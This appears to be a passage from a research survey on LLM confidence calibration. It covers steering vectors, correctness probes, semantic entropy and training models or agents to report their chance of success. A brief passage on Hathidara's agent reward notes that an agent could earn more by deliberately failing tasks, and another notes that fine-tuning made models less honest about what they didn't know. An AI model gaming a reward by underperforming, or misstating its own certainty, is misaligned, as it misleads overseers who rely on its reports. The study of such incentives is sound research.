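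The interventions used open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, and the tests on GPT-4o and DeepSeek used only their outputs. Nearly all the tasks required a short answer without reasoning. An agent's closing message may follow thousands of tokens of commands and results, and it often makes several claims, so no single newline marks the end of the answer. Magistral's reasoning spread confidence information over enough tokens to make ablating the newline ineffective. An agent's run could spread it much further, and the agent might then form its confidence only when someone asks for it.

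## Steering stated uncertainty toward the internal estimate

If a model's activations contain a better estimate of success than the one it writes, steering might bring the written estimate closer to the internal one without retraining. Kumaran and colleagues raised or lowered Gemma's stated confidence by adding a vector at the newline, but they pushed every question by the same amount. To calibrate the model, a method would also have to use the internal estimate to set the push for each question, making it large where the stated confidence is far from the estimate and zero where they agree.

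### Extracting and adding a direction

Researchers find a direction for uncertainty by subtracting average activations h at one layer, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did for correctness:

r = mean(h on uncertain replies) − mean(h on certain replies)

Anything that varies in the same way in both groups, such as the topic, mostly cancels. Dividing r by its length gives a vector v of length 1. While the model generates a new reply, they replace its activation with

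h' = h + αv

A positive α pushes the reply towards uncertainty and a negative one towards certainty. Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) on uncertain replies and (1, 1) on certain ones. Then r is (2, 0) and v is (1, 0). With α = 0.5, an activation of (1.2, 4) becomes (1.7, 4), and its second number, which might encode the subject of the question, doesn't change. In a real model, later layers process the altered activation, so steering can also affect things that v doesn't represent.

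The same α can push one model strongly and another weakly, because their activations differ in length. In their abstention experiments, Kumaran and colleagues therefore scaled the steering vectors to 3% of the length of the residual stream before multiplying them by a constant.

### A direction for hedging

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, measured uncertainty from the wording of a reply instead of asking for a number. They define verbal uncertainty as 1 minus the probability a listener would assign to the claim after hearing the reply. Llama 3.1 70B acted as the judge in place of a listener, scoring each reply's decisiveness from 0 to 1. In the judge's examples, a reply that starts with "I think" and names one episode of a television series scores 0.8 for decisiveness, and a reply that declines to answer scores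 0. A question's verbal uncertainty is the average over several sampled replies.

Ji and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on three sets of short factual questions (TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA). The prompt told the models to hedge if they were unsure. The researchers took the activations at the last token of each question and subtracted the average for the most decisively answered questions from the average for the least decisively answered ones.

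From the middle layers onwards, the two groups formed separate clusters, and the directions from the three question sets were very similar. Adding the direction made replies hedge more, and subtracting it made them hedge less. A direction from TriviaQA also worked on the other two sets. Because language models had both selected the examples and scored the results, Ji and colleagues repeated the extraction on TriviaQA with Llama, this time measuring each reply's similarity to stock phrases such as "I simply don't know". The resulting direction had the same effect. Qwen was much less sensitive to steering than the other models, which they attribute to its longer activation vectors.

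They conclude that a single direction governs verbal uncertainty. Their steering results show that moving a model's activations along this direction is enough to change how much it hedges. They did not show that hedging depends on nothing else, which would have required erasing the direction and finding that the hedging disappeared. They also computed a separate direction for each layer and used 12 to 17 layers, depending on the model, so the direction is "single" only within a layer.

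### Semantic entropy as the target

The estimate that Ji and colleagues steer towards is the semantic entropy of ten sampled answers to each question:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in the i-th group with the same meaning. When they asked when McDonald's sold its millionth burger, four answers said the model couldn't verify a date, three gave a date in 1954 or 1955, and three others each formed a group of their own. The entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.42. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed, and ln 10 = 2.30 if no two did.

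This uncertainty estimate comes from resampled answers and not from a probe, although it is often described as the model's internal uncertainty. Anyone who can query the model ten times can compute it without seeing an activation. Ji and colleagues therefore measure a mismatch between the wording of the replies and the variation in their content, which is different from the reporting gap.

Semantic entropy is also an imperfect predictor of the model's errors. When asked to divide a third by a half, Llama repeatedly divided 3 by 0.5 and got 6, and its ten answers had an entropy of 0. When asked which horse won the 2013 Grand National, it named the right horse in every answer shown but added different jockeys and finishing times, and the entropy was 1.83.

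Verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy were only moderately correlated. Averaged over the three question sets, the correlation was 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.28 for Mistral, 0.32 for Qwen and 0.60 for Llama 3.1 70B. On PopQA alone, it was 0.05 for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Detecting wrong answers from both signals

Ji and colleagues trained a logistic regression on semantic entropy and verbal uncertainty to predict hallucinations, which they define as wrong answers that are not refusals. Using both scores gave a higher AUROC than semantic entropy alone in all nine combinations of model and question set. The AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.797 for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA and from 0.534 to 0.754 for Qwen on PopQA. In the Qwen case, verbal uncertainty alone reached 0.757, so adding semantic entropy did not improve the prediction.

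The combination improved on the better of the two single scores by at most 0.045. The definition of a hallucination also favours verbal uncertainty, because a refusal can't be a hallucination and gets the highest possible uncertainty score. Part of the verbal score's success therefore comes from recognising refusals.

### Matching the wording to the entropy

The calibration method first flags replies as likely hallucinations, then steers them by an amount that depends on the mismatch:

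α = semantic entropy / ln 10 − verbal uncertainty

If the difference is negative, α is set to 0, and each model has an upper limit on α. For example, a reply with an entropy of 1.42, which converts to 0.62, and a verbal uncertainty of 0.10 gets α = 0.62 − 0.10 = 0.52. The method can only add hedging, so it can't help a model that hedges an answer it gives every time.

One question was which river, besides the Hudson and the East, bounds Manhattan. The model originally answered the Harlem River, which is correct. With α = 0.70, it still named the Harlem but said it wasn't certain, and with α = 1.4, it said it couldn't verify the name.

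The table gives averages over the three question sets, before and after steering.

| Model | Confident wrong answers | All wrong answers | Correct answers | Refusals | Wording and entropy disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 32.4% → 25.7% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 35.8% → 28.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 46.9% → 35.4% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 41.7% → 21.7% |
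| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 48.1% → 43.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 39.5% → 32.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 29.7% → 27.0% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 16.9% → 12.3% |

The last column is the share of questions on which one measure is above its threshold and the other is below. Ji and colleagues report a 28.4% improvement in alignment, which matches the average relative fall in this column across the four models. Confident wrong answers fell by 29.6%, also as a relative average across the models. The first figure measures agreement with semantic entropy and the second measures the tone of wrong answers, so neither shows that the model's wording became a good guide to whether it is right.

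For Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral, about two thirds of the drop in confident wrong answers came from the models refusing more often and so giving fewer wrong answers of any kind. The added refusals mostly replaced wrong answers. Mistral's refusals rose by 13.4 percentage points but its correct answers fell by only 1.9, even though about half of the answers it gave before steering were correct. One of the lost correct answers was to the Grand National question, where the steered model said it couldn't give the winner.

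Some of the benefit of steering doesn't depend on the hedging direction. When Ji and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B's flagged replies on TriviaQA with random vectors, confident wrong answers fell from 23.3% to 20.1%, compared with 19.0% for the hedging direction. On NQ-Open and PopQA, the hedging direction did much better than random vectors.

Another version does use the activations, with one probe predicting semantic entropy and another predicting verbal uncertainty, both from the last token of the question. It took less compute because it needed no resampling, but it worked less well. On TriviaQA it lowered the rate of confident wrong answers only from 23.3% to 22.3%. On PopQA it lowered the rate from 33.7% to 29.7%, but the average verbal uncertainty of correct answers rose from 0.17 to 0.39.

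### Steering towards a probe's estimate

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, take their steering target from a probe trained on correctness. They argue that models state poorly calibrated confidence because they fail to read out an estimate they already have. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on mathematics, trivia and multiple-choice questions.

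Miao and Ungar used three prompts to separate answering from rating. One asked the model to solve a problem, another asked it to rate its chance of solving the problem but not attempt it, and a joint prompt asked for a rating followed by a solution. They sampled 50 solutions to each problem and used the share that were correct as the model's accuracy on that problem.

They trained two linear probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt, one to predict accuracy and the other to predict stated confidence. Both were ridge regressions, which penalize large weights. On unseen questions, the accuracy probe accounted for 55% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.55), and the confidence probe accounted for 85% of the variation in stated confidence (R² = 0.85). The cosine similarity between the two probes' weight vectors was below 0.04 at every layer. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors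 point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

They also compared two directions, one computed as the average activation at high confidence minus the average at low confidence, and the other computed the same way for accuracy. When the model only rated itself, the cosine between them rose to +0.26 at layer 21. With the joint prompt it was negative, reaching −0.63 at layer 15. The relationship between the two directions therefore depends on the prompt. Miao and Ungar call the negative cosine under the joint prompt the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with assessing it. But the rating comes first in the joint prompt, and they read the activations before the model had written anything, so no written reasoning could have contaminated them.

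They also report that steering confidence during joint generation lowered the model's accuracy, and that stronger steering lowered it more. Their calibration method therefore steers only a separate run in which the model rates itself, not the run in which it solves the problem.

### One question through both stages

Suppose Llama 3.1 8B gets a competition problem. In the first stage, the accuracy probe reads the last token of the prompt that asks for a solution and returns 0.40. Miao and Ungar then calibrate the probe's output on separate validation problems. If the model solved 33% of the validation problems with probe outputs around 0.40, the target becomes 33%.

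The second stage turns this target into a steering strength. They steer the model on validation questions with values of α from −2 to 2 and record the average stated confidence for each. The published averages for Llama on mathematics include these:

| α | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 18.2% | 29.3% | 37.4% | 45.3% | 55.1% | 71.4% | 85.8% |

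The target of 33% lies between the values for α = −0.50 and α = −0.25, and linear interpolation gives α ≈ −0.39. The vector is scaled to the average length of the activations at its layer, so steering shifts the activations by about 39% of that length. The model rates the problem 50 times with this steering, and the average rating is its final stated confidence. If the unsteered model solves the problem in 16 of 50 attempts (32%), a rating of 33% is off by one percentage point.

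This would work less well if the model's original rating for the problem was unusual, because the steering strength comes from the average curve. On average, α = −0.39 lowers confidence by about 12 points. If the unsteered rating was 70% and steering lowered it by the same amount, the result would be about 58%, far above the target.

Miao and Ungar report expected calibration error (ECE) on mathematics problems. They compare their method with SteerConf, which combines ratings collected under prompts that range from cautious to confident. They do not compare it with fine-tuning methods.

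| Model | ECE, unsteered | ECE, SteerConf | ECE, two-stage steering | Reduction from unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.463 | 0.037 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.033 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.107 | 3.4 times |

The paper describes the improvement as 4 to 7 times, but its figures range from 3.4 to 10.6 times. The average error on a single question was still 9 to 12 percentage points.

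The comparison also leaves out two simple alternatives: rescaling the unsteered ratings with the same validation questions, and reporting the probe's estimate directly. Steering aims to make the model write that estimate, so it is unlikely to beat the probe by much. Without an AUROC for the steered ratings, it is unclear whether they separate solvable from unsolvable problems better than the original ratings did.

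### Base models and instruction-tuned models

The calibration results are for base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants. Miao and Ungar also applied the base models' confidence vectors to the instruction-tuned versions. Llama's average stated confidence was 87.8% without steering, 39.2% at α = −0.50 and 11.4% at α = −0.75, so the direction at least partly survives instruction tuning. They suggest that instruction-tuned models are overconfident because they fail to read out an internal estimate that is still present. But they tested only the direction for stated confidence, so the experiment does not show whether the accuracy estimate also survives.

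Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, finds that the direction separating true from false statements is very similar in base models and their post-trained versions, and that the direction from one can be used to steer the other. Du also finds that entropy neurons, which control how widely a model spreads probability over possible next tokens, don't account for the difference in confidence between the two versions. So a representation of truth seems to survive post-training, but the change in confidence is still unexplained.

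### What orthogonal probes can show

Miao and Ungar infer from the near-zero cosine that the model has an accurate estimate and fails to use it. But two probes with orthogonal weights can still give closely related scores. Suppose two activation values x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9 across questions. An accuracy probe with weights (1, 0) reads x₁, and a confidence probe with weights (0, 1) reads x₂. The cosine between the weights is 0, but the correlation between the scores is 0.9. In general, the covariance between the scores of two probes is

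w₁ᵀ Σ w₂

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, so the angle between the weights isn't enough to determine it. The two ways of deriving directions illustrate the problem, since the ridge weights gave a cosine near 0 and the subtracted averages gave +0.26.

Orthogonality is also expected by default, because the cosine between two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space is typically within about 0.03 of zero. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), a study of how models represent different languages, makes a similar point and therefore focuses on pairs of concepts that are not orthogonal.

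Miao and Ungar addressed part of this objection by comparing sets of ten directions for each property. The confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its R² after they removed the ten accuracy directions from the activations, and the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% after they removed the ten confidence directions. This test gives better evidence than the cosine does that the two probes rely on mostly different information. However, they removed the directions from saved activations, not from a running model, so the test can't show what the model uses when it writes its rating.

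The way the steering vector was built makes it less likely to align with accuracy. To collect high and low ratings for the same question, Miao and Ungar used 11 versions of the prompt, most of which told the model how confident to be. One told it to assume it was probably wrong and to rate most problems below 20. Taking the difference within each question removes the effect of difficulty, as they intended, but it also removes the effect of accuracy, which is the same for every version of the prompt. The resulting vector may mainly reflect compliance with an instruction to sound confident.

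*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) studied Gemma 4 31B, whose activations carried no more information about correctness than its outputs did. The model answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions and rated its confidence. It later saw each answer again and chose to commit to it or abstain. Kumaran trained two probes on activations at the token just after the original answer, one to predict correctness and the other to predict the later choice. The probes' weight vectors were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.01.

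The probe for whether Gemma would later stand by its answer had an AUROC of 0.94, about 0.12 higher than a predictor that combined the model's stated and token confidence. The probe for whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66, the same as the combined predictor. The activations therefore held extra information about Gemma's later choice but not about correctness.

Across eight models, stated confidence predicted whether a model would answer or abstain better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Kumaran steered Gemma 4 towards low stated confidence, using only the part of the steering vector orthogonal to the vector for token confidence, and the model abstained more often. Lowering a model's stated confidence may therefore also make it withhold answers, which would fit the extra refusals that Ji and colleagues saw.

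Steering along one direction can affect another even when the two are orthogonal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing one direction that controls refusal changed how strongly the model expressed an orthogonal one in later layers. The usual view, given in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), is that features can be changed independently only if their directions are orthogonal. *The Geometry of Refusal* proposes a stricter criterion, under which two directions are independent if removing either leaves the other's expression unchanged.

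### Steering the assessment instead of the statement

Adding an accuracy probe's direction to a model's activations as it runs can test whether the model uses that signal. Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) did this in *Confidence is Not Competence* and measured the effect on the model's answers. They used three models with 4 to 24 billion parameters. They selected 423 problems that a model had solved and 423 that it had failed, balanced for topic and matched for length, and trained a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt. The probe classified 70% to 75% of the problems correctly, and more flexible classifiers did no better.

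Sanyal and colleagues then added the probe's weight vector to the activation at that token. On hard mathematics problems that the model usually failed, the probe's predicted chance of success rose from 0.04 to 0.97, but accuracy stayed at 8.4%. Steering in the opposite direction on problems that the model usually solved lowered the prediction from 0.94 to 0.05, and accuracy went from 91.3% to 91.2%. Logic puzzles, coding and planning gave the same result in both directions. They conclude that the model's belief about whether it can solve a problem has no causal effect on whether it does.

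The change in the probe's prediction doesn't show that steering changed what the model believes. The probe computes w·h + b, where h is the activation and w and b are the probe's weights and bias. Adding αw to the activation, where α is the steering strength, therefore raises the result by α‖w‖² whatever the rest of the network does. Asking the model for its confidence after steering would have shown whether anything downstream responded, but the experiment didn't include this. Steering may have altered an assessment that has no influence on problem-solving, or it may have altered nothing that the model uses.

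To explain this, they measured how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy and found 34 to 44 for the assessments before an answer, but 16 to 18 for the reasoning that follows. They argue that a small push in the higher-dimensional space can't redirect the reasoning. But they didn't vary the number of dimensions, and a push at a single token might fail for simpler reasons. In the newline experiments, steering had no effect at the tokens on either side of the newline.

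If the assessment had no effect on the answer, a developer could adjust it to improve calibration without making the model worse at the task. The evidence on this is mixed. Accuracy didn't change here, but it fell by about 1 to 2 points with Ji and colleagues' method and also fell in Miao and Ungar's joint runs.

### Steering an agent's final report

No published experiment seems to steer an agent's activations to change the confidence or the claim of success in its final report. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) uses "steering" to mean inserting a message into an agent's run. It replays a recorded AppWorld run up to some step, inserts the message, lets the agent finish, and measures the change in task score. Every way of choosing the message lowered the scores of runs that had originally succeeded. Kaur and colleagues did steer an agent's activations, but they too measured only how well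 it did the task.

Neither calibration method would transfer easily to agents. Computing semantic entropy for an agent would mean repeating the whole task ten times and resetting its environment each time. Resampling only the closing message would take little compute, but an agent that wrote "all done" every time would have an entropy of 0, which would indicate certainty even if the task had failed.

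Miao and Ungar's probe is applied to the prompt, so it would give every attempt at a task the same estimate. A probe applied at the end of a run could give each attempt its own estimate, but it would first have to predict success more accurately than the agent's own claims on the same runs. If it did, a developer could show the probe's estimate next to the agent's report instead of steering the activations.

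## Training models to report what their activations show

Developers have to apply steering on every run, but training changes the weights only once. The trained model should then state its confidence more accurately without a probe or steering vector. Many of these studies use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

### Choosing the target

The simplest training target for a model's stated confidence is whether its answer was correct. *ConfTuner* (2025) asks a model for its confidence, takes the probabilities it assigns to the possible confidence values, and uses a Brier score to compare that distribution with the outcome. *Rewarding Doubt* uses reinforcement learning with a reward based on the logarithmic scoring rule, so a wrong answer at 95% confidence gets a much lower reward than one at 60%. Each outcome is only 0 or 1, but over many similar questions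 a model scores best by stating its success rate.

*Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) resamples a model's answers to each question and trains the model to write the percentage that are correct, which gives a smoother target. An added penalty limits how far the model's other predictions move from those of the original model.

The training target can also be independent of whether the answer is correct. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) compares how decisively a model words each claim with a confidence estimated from the model itself. If that estimate comes from agreement among the model's sampled answers, a model that firmly repeats the same wrong answer counts as faithful.

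A probe's output gives each answer its own number from a single run, but training then copies the probe's errors as well.

None of these targets helps much if a model's stated confidence doesn't depend on its answer. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, identify this as a main cause of overconfidence and fine-tune models to base their confidence on the answer they gave. The problem may vary by model, since Gemma's stated confidence did depend on its answer in the newline experiments.

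### A probe as the teacher

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) tested whether a probe's output is a useful training target. Five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters stated their confidence before and after answering each question. Kale trained probes on the activations at the last token of each confidence prompt. The table compares the best probe with the stated confidence on the same test questions.

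| Probe minus stated confidence | Factual recall | Mathematics | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, before answering | −0.18 | −0.01 | −0.20 |
| ECE, after answering | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| AUROC, before answering | +0.11 | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| AUROC, after answering | +0.10 | +0.07 | +0.15 |

The probes were trained on about a thousand graded answers, while the stated confidence was uncorrected. Much of the calibration gain may therefore come from a difference in scale, but the gains in AUROC can't come from rescaling.

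Kale then trained a predictor on activations from before the answer to match the output of the probe that reads activations after it. On factual questions, the predictor's AUROC averaged 0.731 across models, compared with 0.696 for a probe trained directly on outcomes at the same early point and 0.756 for the later probe. Based on these averages, the predictor closed 58% of the gap between the two probes on factual questions, 72% on logic and 53% on mathematics. The paper reports 66%, 59% and 32%, perhaps because it averages over models differently.

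Kale also reports that the predictor had lower calibration error than a directly trained early probe when each had only 25 training examples. But the predictor's teacher was trained on the full training set, so the predictor indirectly used far more labels. The method also leaves the language model unchanged, so it shows that a probe can be used to train another small predictor, but not that a language model can learn to write what the probe finds.

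*Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026) trains eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using a linear probe's output as the target. Before training, the probes had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88 on seven of the models, while the models' average stated confidence was 95% to 99%. After training, the stated confidence of models with up to 32 billion parameters recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

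The results for larger models are weaker. At 70 billion parameters, a two-stage version of the training closed 66% of the gap, but only when the researcher read the probabilities the model gave to the confidence tokens. A user who sees only the written number wouldn't get this benefit. The study also reports that these probabilities worked in cases where the written confidence failed.

Patching suggests that the training changed how information reaches the model's stated confidence. Patching activations at the token where the model writes its confidence worked in both directions and left 83% of the answers unchanged. Patching in the middle of the question had no effect beyond chance. The paper interprets this as a routing problem, in which the network holds the information but little of it reaches the token where the model writes its confidence. That fits the newline experiments, although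 the patching doesn't identify which components changed.

### The failed experiment on Gemma 3 4B

An earlier experiment with resampled answers shows how easily this training can fail. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) filed a plan that listed the results that would end the project before collecting any evaluation data. Gemma 3 4B answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The number of correct answers to a question set the confidence the model was trained to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli kept only the questions on which the model's most common answer was correct, to avoid training it on wrong answers.

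On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. These results met the plan's condition for stopping. The filter had removed 893 questions, most with a target confidence of 5%, and kept 1,107, most with a target of 95%, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from.

In an unplanned run, Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same targets, shuffled across the questions, reached 0.501. The control fitted its training data about as well, so the improvement on new questions came from the link between each question and its target.

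The trained model almost always gave its confidence as either 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 77% of the time when it gave 95% and 22% of the time when it gave 5%, so the two groups differed in accuracy, but the model was still badly calibrated. It also didn't rank answers reliably better within groups of similar difficulty. Accuracy fell to 49.7%, almost the same drop as in the failed version, so the wrong answers in the training set probably didn't cause the drop.

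Cacioli describes the target as the model's self-consistency and compares the result with the ten-sample score's AUROC of 0.999. That score counts answers that match the answer key, which is why its AUROC is nearly perfect. Probes on the untrained model are a fairer comparison, with AUROCs of 0.619 to 0.837 depending on layer and token. Training moved the AUROC of the model's stated confidence into this range, but it stayed below 0.837.

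On MMLU, which was not used in training, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%. This gain is hard to interpret because the trained model formatted its answers differently, and the control gave a readable answer to only 66 of 498 questions.

### Rewards, and the activations before and after

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, rewarded the real outcome and then examined how the activations had changed. Their method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward for a stated confidence p is 2p − p² if the answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. If the chance of being right is q, the average reward is

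2pq − p²

which is highest at p = q, where it equals q². The model therefore earns most by stating its true chance, and it earns more still by being right more often.

On factual questions, training reduced the expected calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. A model that always stated 35.8% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.230, so training taught the model to distinguish right answers from wrong ones as well as to lower its confidence.

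Guo and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into next-token probabilities as if the network ended there. Before training, the model favoured high digits at the position where it writes its confidence, whether its answer was right or wrong. After training, the late layers shifted towards low digits for wrong answers. A measure of similarity between the two models' activations showed little change overall. They conclude that training sharpened a structure that the original model already had. The logit lens alone can't establish this, because the digits the original model favoured didn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

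A second experiment trained the model to insert a marker of uncertainty while it was still reasoning. The reward for a correct answer was 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, and the reward for a wrong answer was −2 without the marker and 0 with it. If the marker doesn't affect the answer, inserting it gives a higher expected reward when the chance of being right is below 57%. The share of wrong answers that contained the marker rose from 38% to 59%.

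Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, because the model finished more of its answers. The share of responses with a final answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%, while accuracy among those responses was about 30% before training and 29% after. This training changed the late layers much more than the confidence training did.

Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values that a model produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out this limitation and proposes supervised training first to widen the range of values. The limitation matters most for a model that almost always writes 95% or more, because the reward has few low values to reinforce.

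### Confidence at every step of an agent's run

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara trained a Qwen2.5-7B agent to state after each action how likely the whole run was to succeed. The main reward is a Brier score turned upside down:

r = 1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. If p is the true chance of success given everything so far, the average reward is

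1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The agent's choice of c affects only the last term, which is zero when c = p. For example, at p = 0.2 the average reward is 0.84 for stating 20%, 0.75 for stating 50% and 0.35 for stating 90%.

An agent could also raise this reward by failing on purpose, because a well-calibrated agent's average reward is 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.84 at p = 0.2 but 1 at p = 0. When the agent trains on its own runs, the reward also includes Y with the same weight. The average then becomes 1 + p², which increases with p, so the agent no longer has an incentive to fail. The agents' success rate stayed at 19% to 20%.

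The first experiments trained the model offline, on steps from recorded runs of the untrained agent. The reward also included points for matching the recorded action and for using the right format. The table gives AUROCs for predicting a run's outcome from a single step. TextWorld is a set of text adventure games. Token entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, and low entropy counts as high confidence.

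| Environment | Stated confidence, before → after | Token entropy, before → after | Step number and output length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 → 0.681 | 0.741 → 0.660 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 → 0.722 | 0.667 → 0.399 | 0.855 |
| WebShop | 0.462 → 0.850 | 0.806 → 0.430 | 0.799 |

Token entropy predicted task success better than stated confidence did before training, but worse afterwards. On ALFWorld, however, the untrained model's entropy was still a better predictor than the trained model's stated confidence.

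The starting values also understate the untrained model's performance. On WebShop, it wrote a readable confidence in only 8% of samples, and the analysis counted each missing value as 50%. On the steps where it wrote one, its AUROC was 0.610 for ALFWorld and 0.619 for TextWorld, so the gains in these two environments are smaller than those in the table.

Step number and output length alone predicted task success better than the trained confidence in two of the three environments, because failing runs last longer. After Hathidara removed the effect of these two factors by regression, the trained confidence still had AUROCs of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, while the untrained confidence was near chance. So part of the trained signal doesn't depend on how far along the run is.

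Six forms of reward gave similar results on WebShop, with AUROCs of 0.820 to 0.882. One of them, based on the absolute difference between c and Y, encourages extreme values because it is highest when c is 0 or 1, not when c equals p. It still reached 0.839, since AUROC depends only on how the values are ranked.

In the online experiments, the agent trained on six of its own attempts at each ALFWorld task. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Most of this improvement came from learning how rare success is. Only 4.6% to 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, and always predicting that average would also give a Brier score of 0.044 to 0.054. On the first three steps, where success was more common, the trained agents did slightly better than a constant prediction, with Brier scores of 0.137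 to 0.157 compared with 0.151 to 0.162.

An extra reward term explains some of the remaining calibration error. For two of the four agents, Hathidara added 0.1 × 4c(1 − c) to the Brier reward, where c is the stated confidence, to keep c away from 0 and 1. If the true chance of success is p, this term moves the confidence that maximizes expected reward from p to (p + 0.2)/1.4, so an agent should state about 18% at a step with a 5.7% chance of success. These two agents had a mean confidence of 16% and an ECE of about 0.115. The other two had a different extra term, a mean confidence of about 8% and an ECE of about 0.054.

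Hathidara also compared steps from different tasks, whole tasks with one another, and attempts at the same task. A control agent was rewarded for the task and the format but not for calibration.

| AUROC on live ALFWorld runs | Untrained | Control | Four calibration-trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three steps, all tasks mixed | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.737–0.790 |
| First three steps, whole tasks | 0.825 | 0.858 | 0.848–0.897 |
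| First three steps, same task | 0.606 | 0.571 | 0.585–0.661 |
| First step, all tasks mixed | 0.562 | 0.568 | 0.642–0.700 |
| First step, same task | 0.529 | 0.507 | 0.450–0.602 |

The clearest gain is at the first step, before the agent has seen the result of any action. In a separate check using its most likely output, the untrained agent stated exactly 50% confidence at this step on all 64 tasks, whereas the trained agents already gave higher confidence to tasks they would solve. Hathidara attributes this to training tasks where all six attempts end the same way, because the reward then moves every confidence on that task in one direction, including the first.

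The agents did not get detectably better at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, and none met the standard Hathidara had set in advance. Only 15 to 20 of the 128 test tasks had both successful and failed attempts, so the test could have missed a small effect. On TextWorld, the AUROC for attempts at the same task rose by 0.070 over the first three steps on tasks shared by both versions of the agent, but it stayed near 0.5 overall. A control experiment did not separate the effect of the calibration reward from the effect of writing the confidence more reliably.

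The study didn't probe the agent's activations, so it doesn't show how much of the information in them the agent learned to report. *Goal-Drift Probes* used the same base model on ALFWorld, so a direct comparison would be fairly easy.

### Information the model had or information it learned

Training may improve a model's stated confidence only by teaching it to report information it already had, in which case the improvement is evidence of an earlier reporting gap. But training may instead teach the model which kinds of question it gets wrong, and then the original model may have had nothing to report.

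*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* supports the first explanation for Llama 3.1 8B. Before any task-specific training, the model's stated confidence matched the uncertainty in its answer probabilities better than chance. Fine-tuning it on a game in which it chose whether to answer or delegate improved this match, although the game's labels contained no confidence values. A shared internal signal would explain this transfer, but the target was the model's uncertainty about its answer, not whether the answer was correct.

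In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning had made models less honest about what they didn't know, and that restoring selected neurons to their earlier state recovered 33% of the lost honesty. The models had therefore kept at least part of their ability to recognize what they didn't know, even though their answers didn't show it.

The agent results fit the second explanation better. Hathidara's agents mainly learned to rank tasks from the first step, and a separate classifier trained on task descriptions and outcomes might do the same. The question classifier that beat the trivia probes had no access to the tested model. High accuracy on new questions therefore doesn't show which explanation is right, even with a shuffled control, because what is learned about question difficulty also applies to new questions.

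A sharper test would be to train two models on the same questions, each to predict its own successes and the other's. If each predicted its own better, it would have learned to use information about itself. Kadavath and colleagues found a small effect of this kind, but they retrained the whole model, so they couldn't tell whether it had that information before training.

### The probe after training

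A probe is fitted to the activations of a particular model. Fine-tuning changes those activations, so the old probe may fail even if the information is still there. A fair test would rerun the old probe and also fit a new one. Guo and colleagues found that confidence training left activations nearly unchanged, which suggests that an old probe might still work after it. There is less reason to expect this after their marker training, which reshaped the late layers.

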